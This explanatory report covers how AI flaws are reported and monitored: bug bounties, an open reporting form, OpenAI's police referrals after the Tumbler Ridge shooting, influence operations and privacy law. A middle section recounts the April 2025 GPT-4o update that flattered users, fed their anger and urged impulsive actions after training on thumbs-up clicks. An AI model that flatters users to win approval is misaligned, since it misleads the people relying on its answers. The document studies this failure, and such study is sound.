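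Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle security flaws. A company can't easily pay someone it can't identify, which explains why bounty programmes don't allow anonymous reports, but not why OpenAI's unpaid content form doesn't. An employee who sees a chatbot at work giving customers dangerous advice may not report it if the form asks for a name.

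Eight of the systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors or publish them. The lack of sharing matters most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the person who found it has to fill in a different form for each company.

FLARE-AI's remedy is a single open-source form of the same name. It starts with yes-or-no questions about whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. They can download the completed report or send it to any of dozens of companies, agencies and databases.

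Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real faults they had found, which led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option for some questions. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They consulted developers, researchers and other professionals, mostly from North America and Europe, so the form is also untested on patients who just want to report a wrong answer.

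### The flattering update of April 2025

A company can use a thumbs-down in two ways. It can review the answer, and if the answer turns out to be right, the review has only taken a couple of minutes and the flag has no further effect. Or it can train the model on users' ratings, making answers like those with a thumbs-up more likely and answers like those with a thumbs-down less likely. Then nobody checks whether a particular user was right, and the model learns whatever users tend to approve of.

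Users don't rate answers on accuracy alone. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a post on the software practitioner's blog tianpan.co, describes a code reviewer that gets a thumbs-down for finding a real bug and a calendar assistant that gets one for correctly saying there is no free slot before Friday. The post offers no measurements, but the problem it describes has affected one of the world's most popular chatbots.

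OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

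OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Two replies to someone with a weak business plan, with invented scores between 0 and 1, show how that can go wrong.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 |
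| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. At a weight of one half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, although the honest reply's lead on the main signal is unchanged.

OpenAI attributed only part of the problem to the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked good alone but that they might have contributed to the problem in combination. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The tianpan.co post goes further than OpenAI did by attributing the weakening to the click signal alone.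 OpenAI didn't publish a test with the clicks removed, so exactly how much they contributed is unknown.

The clicks also helped the update pass its final test. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their clicks, preferences and habits with those of other users. These users liked the flattering version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. Because the model had been trained to win approval, the users' approval was weak evidence of its quality.

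After the release, user feedback was among the signs OpenAI watched over the weekend when it realised its mistake. This kind of feedback had probably made the model worse, but it was useful as a warning once people at the company looked into what it meant.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy and hallucination, even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It didn't promise to stop training on clicks. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. That worry is reasonable for raw clicks. It would be safer to have someone check a sample of the flagged answers and train only on the flags that person confirms. This would cost more, but an honest answer that annoyed its reader would no longer count as a mistake.

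### The cost of sorting reports

Reviewing reports probably costs more than paying rewards for them. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users pressed thumbs-down once a week, OpenAI would receive a million flags a week, and spending two minutes on each would take about 830 full-time staff. So the company has to review a sample or use software to group similar complaints. A group of 200 flags on answers about pancreatic cancer is worth a doctor's time, even if most of the flags wouldn't be individually.

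Bounties receive far fewer reports, but each takes longer to check, and language models have made plausible reports easy to write. In July 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. The earlier model of reporters' incentives predicts this result.

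Private schemes usually admit only invited researchers, which reduces the work of sorting reports but shuts out newcomers. OpenAI's November changes take a gentler approach. Good reports earn a multiple of the base reward, and a proof that the attack works reliably saves the engineers time. Unlike a penalty for rejected reports, the multiplier doesn't punish someone who is unsure. However, the new five-tier loyalty scheme favours people who already report often.

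Companies may come to rely less on outsiders to find ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce them, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced a joint exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use those models to attack its systems. Software suits automated searches because a program can confirm that an attack worked. It is harder to check whether medical advice would mislead a patient, so users' reports should remain useful there for longer.

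### Legal protection for reporters

Testing a company's safeguards can look much like attacking them, so many reporting schemes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. Together, that is roughly 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five.

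OpenAI's 2024 rules extend this protection to research on a model's answers, even though such research earns no reward. Researchers must use their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service, and report what they find without threats or conditions. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. The terms are sensible, but a researcher who breaks one by accident may lose the protection when they need it.

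A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors. This is a particular danger for people reporting image generators that produce child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

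Reporters often have to agree to confidentiality in exchange for protection. OpenAI's 2024 rules require them to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. The biology programme's non-disclosure agreement has a stronger justification, since a working method for getting weapons advice is true information that can do great harm. But if only the company knows how many people succeeded, the public can't judge how well its safeguards work. Publishing the number of confirmed jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them would reveal little to attackers.

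### The privacy of reported conversations

A company usually can't judge a flagged answer without seeing the question, and often the messages before it. A patient who reports bad dietary advice may therefore show a reviewer their diagnosis, medicines and worries about dying. The conversation can also contain details about other people who never agreed to share them. Someone who reports Grok for revealing a neighbour's address has to repeat or attach the address to prove it.

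Sending one report to several organisations creates more copies, which raises the risk of exposure. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by letting people create and download a report anonymously, without storing anything on its server. It shares the report only if the reporter chooses. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is another reason not to keep one.

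A company could let users who press the thumbs-down button choose how much of the conversation to send. It could then remove names before a reviewer reads the text, and delete the text once the fault is fixed. It should also ask separately for permission to use the text in training, because someone who presses the button to complain about an answer has agreed, at most, to let the company find out what went wrong.

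## Cases in which monitoring led to bans or police referrals

With live monitoring, the company decides which conversations its staff read, whereas a user who presses the thumbs-down button chooses to share one. The company sometimes passes monitored conversations to the police. In the case that has drawn the most attention to this practice, OpenAI read the messages but didn't tell the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

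In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account while scanning for signs of misuse, including violence. Staff considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including children at a school. The attacker also injured about 25 people before dying by suicide, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

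The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the authorities after the attack, and that Canadian officials asked why it hadn't done so earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people it has banned, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave the details to the police.

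O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. It may now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI had begun working with these experts "several months" before the letter, so it may have made some of the changes before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, applying them to recently banned accounts might have returned this one to a reviewer in time. O'Leary doesn't say when the criteria changed and doesn't mention any such review.

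In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

### What is established and what is alleged

OpenAI has acknowledged the alarm, the review, the ban, the lack of a referral and the second account, but how it decided against a referral is in dispute. British Columbia has sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It also argues that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested either claim. O'Leary's letter gives the outcome of the review but not whether anyone disagreed with it.

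The right remedy depends on which version is correct. If managers overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police, the reviewers recognised the danger even under the old criteria, and the company should change who has the final say. If the reviewers saw no case for a referral, new criteria and expert advice are a better response.

The user's conversations with ChatGPT would help settle this, but they are not public, and OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them. The province's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

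OpenAI has also asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of claims connected with the shooting. It argues that a court in British Columbia should hear them because many witnesses and records are there, and because the attack raises questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. The province replies that OpenAI's decision not to report the user was made in the United States. Judging the monitoring requires OpenAI's own records, although records from British Columbia may explain a good deal about the attack.

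### Where the safeguards failed

The automatic check picked out this account from those of hundreds of millions of users eight months before the attack, and staff closed it. But by its own later criteria, OpenAI should also have told the police, and the ban didn't stop the user from using ChatGPT through a second account. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the referral decision. It might have caught the second account if the user discussed violence there, but OpenAI hasn't published what that account contained.

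O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automatic systems use. Those systems had already worked in this case, and lower thresholds would give reviewers many more false alarms to read. The promise to get better at recognising banned users who return is more relevant, but it reduces privacy because the company has to keep information about everyone it bans, including the people it bans by mistake.

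A ban is also an odd response to someone who may be dangerous. It ends the only conversation the company can see, and it warns nobody else. The user can switch to another company's chatbot or run an open model at home. A ban protects potential victims mainly when the chatbot was helping to plan an attack, and the public doesn't know whether ChatGPT was doing so.

### Would a lower threshold have prevented the attack?

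A referral in June 2025 could have saved eight lives only if the police had found the user and recognised a danger that OpenAI had judged not to be imminent. They would also have needed legal grounds to do something that still made a difference eight months later. They might have arranged treatment, or they might have left after a short conversation.

We also can't use this case to estimate how many of the other people affected by a lower threshold would go on to attack someone. The public knows about this account only because its owner later killed people. Suppose OpenAI had closed 1,000 accounts that looked equally worrying. The Tumbler Ridge case would look the same whether one of their owners went on to attack someone or 100 did. Referring all the owners would have sent the police to 999 harmless people if there was one attacker, and to 900 if there were 100. If the police could stop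 one attack in ten, the referrals would have had a 10% chance of preventing the attack by a single attacker, and would have prevented about ten attacks if there were 100 attackers.

Referrals that only just met the threshold would be a better guide to where to set it. If the police found a real danger in one of every three, OpenAI should probably lower the threshold, but if they found one in 300, lowering it would mostly add false alarms. OpenAI could compile these figures only if the police told it what they found.

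Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, argues in The Star that the police, rather than company employees, should decide which threats are credible enough to investigate. The police can check whether someone owns a gun or has a history of violence, which OpenAI usually can't. The company would still have to choose which threats to report, so the proposal would lower its threshold for reporting without removing the need for one. Sean Zadig, a chief information security officer, says that judging whether a threat is urgent involves research about the user. Company employees who do that research are investigating customers who may have done nothing wrong.

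### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

OpenAI described its procedure on April 28, 2026. Software flags warning signs using tools such as classifiers, blocklists and matches with known material. Trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation that follows structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

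This sounds much like the test that OpenAI applied in June 2025, but the flexible criteria now let OpenAI treat a threat as imminent even if the user has named no date. That is sensible, because few people who plan a murder will give a chatbot every detail. It also leaves much to the reviewers' judgement, which makes referrals harder for users to predict and for outsiders to audit.

OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but it doesn't describe any way for them to learn that it has given their messages to the police. Warning a suspect in advance could be dangerous, but that reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the police have investigated and found nothing. The company could then tell the user what it sent and to whom.

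Google and Meta have older policies, written for services such as email and social networks, that allow them to give the authorities information they believe could prevent death or serious injury.

OpenAI also has milder options than a ban or a referral. If its software and staff detect signs that a teenager is in acute distress, the company may notify a parent who has linked their account, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes two more options, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

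Pausing a user's access to the chatbot requires much weaker evidence than referring them to the police, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to attack. It could also make matters worse for a lonely person who was using the chatbot to talk themselves out of something.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. That is more than two a day, or about one for every five million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

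*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what OpenAI didn't disclose: the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the number that concerned threats to specific people, the number of arrests or charges, figures for earlier quarters, the number of users or conversations the referrals came from, and any estimate of how many were mistaken. The total therefore doesn't show whether the referrals stopped attacks or mostly sent officers to unhappy people who meant no harm. Without an earlier figure, outsiders can't tell whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals.

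OpenAI does publish other counts of its dealings with the authorities, in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The table sets them beside the new figure.

| Type of contact | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Police referrals over possible violence | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
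| Government requests for other user data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make more than 400 referrals in six months, at least 14 times the number of emergency requests it received in the first half of the year. OpenAI therefore probably contacts the authorities about urgent cases much more often than they contact it. When a government asks for data, OpenAI requires valid legal process unless it sincerely believes that someone's life or physical safety is in urgent danger (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI makes a referral, it acts on its own judgement, and no court examines the evidence before it shares the messages.

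Reports of child exploitation far outnumber reports of violence, partly because an image can be illegal in itself and software can match copies of known images, while violent text needs interpretation.

Even perfectly accurate referrals would reach few of the people who commit violence. Worldwide, there are nearly six homicides a year per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users killed at only a tenth of that rate, they would commit roughly 1,500 homicides a quarter. Most killers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so no referral threshold would catch them.

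OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as support, one about a man in Brazil and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The company picked these two cases from more than 200. They can show that some referrals lead to police action, but not how often referrals prevent violence.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, referrals by country or any other specific figure. The most useful addition would be the outcomes of referrals, such as how often the police found a weapon, brought charges or took no action. OpenAI could also check whether people convicted of serious attacks had accounts that it flagged but didn't refer. It found the second Tumbler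 Ridge account after a name became public, and checking names routinely would give a first estimate of its false negatives.

### What a referral can cost the user

A Florida case, apparently the one OpenAI links to, is an example of a referral working well. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. His plan included places to find her. Police arrested him after OpenAI's report, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

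*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes a case in Brazil in which a 36-year-old man exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months. Police in the state of Espírito Santo say the messages pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

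The man, a farmer, spent 54 days in custody before he was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so the release doesn't show whether he is guilty, and neither does his arrest.

BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes a message in which he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill both him and his son, and that the person refused because the boy was a child. In another message, he asked where his desire to kill people came from. The second message could be a request for help, but if the first is true, he had already taken a step towards murder. A reviewer who saw both would have had good reason to worry about the boy, and the referral seems defensible based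 on what is public.

According to Rijo, the lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a shocking statement may answer a leading question or continue a story that the chatbot suggested. The experts in Diniz's report also stress the need to analyse the full context of such conversations. Sending the whole exchange would expose more of the user's private life, but a company that reports someone to the police should also hand over the parts that might clear him.

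The Brazilian authorities, not OpenAI, decided to hold the man for 54 days. But a company with users worldwide refers people to police in countries that differ in how long they detain suspects and how they treat the mentally ill. The harm from a mistaken referral therefore depends on the country, and the threshold for making one should too. The company should require much stronger evidence where the police are violent or political. This is the main reason to want OpenAI's figures broken down by country.

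A French case looks more like a false alarm, although the source, Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, is only a news aggregator's short summary. In April 2026 an elite police unit arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Officers searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions.

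The man had a history of psychiatric problems, so a visit from a doctor might have been kinder and more useful than a raid. His case also shows how hard it would be to publish an error rate. The prosecution was dropped, but that doesn't show whether he was never dangerous or the arrest stopped him early.

### An influence operation spread over many accounts

Each referral above began with one person writing something alarming. Monitoring can also uncover groups whose individual requests look harmless. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind a covert Russian campaign in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains how the campaign worked.

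Its operators appeared to control the Social Research Center through an invented person. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was the recruits' own research. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also appeared to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

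The forgeries were a small part of what OpenAI saw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. A request to tidy up a progress report about a research center breaks no obvious rule, so a classifier that scores one prompt and one answer would have little basis for blocking it. A threshold low enough to block it would also block ordinary office requests.

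Together, the reports reveal an organisation with a hidden employer and a plan to deceive people. They are also evidence of what the operators believed they had achieved, although the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their boss. OpenAI could confirm some of the claims using the fact-checks and denials.

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia, so the operators had already got past an input restriction before monitoring found them. The bans took away a writing tool, but they couldn't close the center or remove the false documents from circulation. OpenAI observed that the operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

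An investigation that starts with a chatbot's output can also uncover material that no chatbot wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry in August that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed institute in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI reviewed came from elsewhere online. A filter on ChatGPT's answers could not have caught this plagiarism because it took place outside ChatGPT.

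This kind of monitoring can be slow. OpenAI's October report also covered an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been running for about 15 months. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, although the operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

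To find such networks, a company has to store conversations and compare them across accounts to work out which accounts belong together. This is more intrusive than scoring each prompt and deleting it, and it can mistake ordinary people for a campaign. The Iranian operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian, asked it to improve long articles and had it draft pitches to editors. A real Iranian journalist who wanted to publish abroad might do all of that. But the operators used seven false names, which a reviewer can discover only by looking into the authors as well as the prompts. OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the authorities. For a journalist in exile whose chats contain the names of sources, a mistaken referral could be far more dangerous than losing the account.

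## Surveys and law on privacy, speech and appeal

OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian networks by comparing conversations across accounts, and most users consider such conversations private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for emails or social media posts. Even so, almost half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances.

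Each participant also judged 30 short invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Participants found sharing more acceptable if the user had consented or if the conversations no longer contained names and personal details. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (advertising, research or fighting terrorism) made a detectable difference. A general reference to terrorism is very different from a threat against a named person, so the result doesn't mean people reject every police referral.

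Users also know little about what happens to their chats. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the 1,944 Americans surveyed didn't know that most services train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users)* (2026) adds that 43% of parents who use AI had told it something they had never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child, compared with 25% of users without children at home. DuckDuckGo ran the survey and markets itself on privacy, so it had an interest in these results.

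### Opinion on reporting users to the police

In March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report chatbot users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics" (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 32% said yes even if the topic was only potentially illegal, 45% said yes if the topic was illegal, and 9% said no. Support for requiring reports even when the topic was only potentially illegal ranged from 17% among men under 35 to 46% among women aged 55 and over.

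Together, 77% wanted some legal duty, but the question didn't make clear what the duty would cover. Taken literally, it would cover someone who asks about the risks of cocaine, though discussing an illegal topic is rarely a crime. The respondents had just been reminded of a mass shooting, so many were probably thinking of threats to kill.

A much weaker survey found the same percentage on a narrower question. *Vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) reports that 77% of responding subscribers to the Canadian business publication The Logic supported a duty to report suspected imminent violence. Fewer than 1% greatly trusted technology companies with their personal data. The respondents are not typical Canadians, because they subscribe to a business publication and chose to answer its survey.

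Answers change when the question is about privacy in general. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 American adults whether technology companies were more obliged to protect customers' data or to help the government fight terrorism and crime. Of these, 62% chose protecting data and 20% chose helping the government. Yet 75% accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists, while only 24% accepted it for US citizens in general. Live monitoring doesn't fit this distinction well, because a company has to check everyone's conversations to find the few suspects.

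People can also want protections that conflict. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,454 Canadians about young people's use of chatbots, and 79% were concerned about privacy. Between 74% and 80% supported each of several safeguards, including age verification and limits on data collection, although verifying ages usually means collecting more data.

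### Which measures the public accepts

King's doctoral thesis, *Effective and Practical Strategies for Combatting Misinformation* (2025), evaluates measures by public acceptance as well as effect. King asked 1,010 Americans who use social media at least weekly to each rate eight measures from a list of ten. Half imagined a company carrying out the measures, and the other half imagined the government doing so.

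Perceived fairness predicted support best. With a company in charge, each extra point a person gave a measure for fairness on a five-point scale went with about 0.62 points more support, other ratings being equal. The figure was 0.30 for effectiveness and −0.07 for intrusiveness. The fairness question was about how a measure treats different kinds of users, so the result suggests that companies should publish error rates by language and political view. The figures don't prove that perceived fairness causes support, since people may call a measure fair because they already like it.

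Fact-check labels were among the most popular measures. Permanent bans for repeat offenders were the second least popular, even though many participants thought they would work. On average, Republicans supported the measures about 24% less than Democrats did. People generally preferred that companies carry them out rather than the government.

King also asked a few dozen misinformation researchers which types of measure were effective and which the public would accept. The table shows four of the eight types.

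| Type of measure | Experts who thought it effective | Experts who thought the public would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or demoting posts | 77% | 54% |
| Suspending or penalising accounts | 74% | 38% |
| Labelling posts | 67% | 74% |
| Action by users, such as reporting | 49% | 79% |

Of these four, the experts thought the public would most readily accept the one the experts themselves rated least effective. The comparison applies only roughly to chatbots, because removing a public post silences its author, while blocking a chatbot's answer mostly affects the person who asked for it.

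### Whether monitoring deters lawful questions

People who know they may be watched may avoid subjects they have every right to read about. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 study, which tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Views of the articles then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

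The size of this effect is uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 drew readers to articles about terrorism, so views would probably have fallen somewhat by June even without Snowden's disclosures. The clearest result also excludes the article on Hamas, whose traffic jumped during fighting in Gaza. The view counts omitted the growing number of mobile readers. That should have lowered the counts for other articles too, but Penney found no similar drop in a group of popular ones. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms also fell after the disclosures. The disclosures therefore seem likely to have deterred some people, but 30% is probably too high an estimate.

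There is much less direct evidence on chatbots. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot would flag them. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share a chatbot account, found that users softened or deleted sensitive questions when they expected others on the account to see them. Fear of being seen by a flatmate is different from fear of being reported to the police, but either can stop someone from asking. In the YouGov survey, 25% said they had held back a post or message for fear of government monitoring, though the question wasn't about chatbots.

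None of these studies measures how many lawful questions people stopped asking a chatbot because a company monitors it. The high share who discuss their health with ChatGPT suggests that most users are not deterred, but many of them don't know about the monitoring. A company could estimate the effect by comparing how often people raised sensitive subjects before and after it announced a new referral policy, using ordinary subjects such as cooking for a control. This would show whether police referrals keep people from talking about violent or suicidal thoughts, a harm that can't be measured by counting referrals.

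### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to companies that offer chatbots to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Three of its principles bear directly on the four options:

- Purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
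- Data minimisation: it may use only the data that those purposes require.
- Accuracy: it must take reasonable steps to correct or erase personal data that is wrong.

Purpose limitation matters most for flags. A patient who presses thumbs-down on bad dietary advice shares the conversation so that the company can fix the answer. Training a model on the patient's diagnosis is arguably a new purpose. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) examined the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that on at least two of these services, a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's refusal to have that conversation used for training. Christakis recommends that a click never override this refusal.

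Data minimisation matters more for live monitoring. A probe that scores an answer and keeps only the score needs little personal data. Anthropic stores all traffic for its most powerful models for 30 days, which involves far more, and the company has to show that a shorter period or a smaller sample wouldn't be enough. The GDPR doesn't forbid such monitoring, but it sets stricter conditions for health data, which a company may generally use only with explicit consent or under one of a short list of exceptions. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of health data, and software can't detect it without processing the message.

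The same principle applies to fact-checking when a company sends claims to an outside search engine, and to input restriction when it analyses all users' habits to estimate their ages. Removing dangerous documents from the training data requires no information about users.

### American privacy law

The United States has no equivalent general law. As The Star notes, users' privacy from the government rests on laws from the early days of email. The main one, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally stops communication providers from disclosing customers' data to the government, as Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. But a provider may disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay.

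The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. OpenAI would not have broken American law by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge account, and Van Dort says the same of Canadian law. The words "without delay" could also limit disclosures under OpenAI's more flexible criteria, because a threat with no date, target or method may be worrying without being an emergency under the Act. Courts would probably give some latitude to a company that acted in good faith.

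The Act's coverage of chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store messages between people, and it lets the recipient of a message agree to its disclosure. A chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient of everything its users type. If courts accepted that argument, American users would depend mainly on the company's promises for privacy.

### What companies keep

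Christakis found that all five services reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini's interface warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. One company stores chats for five years if the user lets it train on them and for 30 days if the user refuses, although users can delete them earlier.

Companies often keep chats longer if they have been flagged or reviewed. Reviewed chats can remain stored for up to three years after the user deletes them. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, one company may keep flagged conversations for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. At the 1.9% precision in the earlier example, about 98 of every 100 flagged conversations would be false alarms, so the company would keep the novelist's murder scene long after it had deleted other users' unflagged chats.

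Others can demand any data that a company stores. In May 2025 a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted. The affected users had done nothing to become involved in the case. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats under the order from that September.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. Chats in this mode would not be used for training or advertising, would get little human review, and would be stored briefly, with encryption limiting what staff can read. This would protect the cancer patient well, but someone planning a murder could choose the same mode, and live monitoring would be harder. The company would have to rely on automatic checks that run during the chat and store very little.

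### Studying conversations in bulk

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, is meant to show how people use Claude without staff reading their chats. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can then see, for example, that many people ask for help with job applications, but not who those people are.

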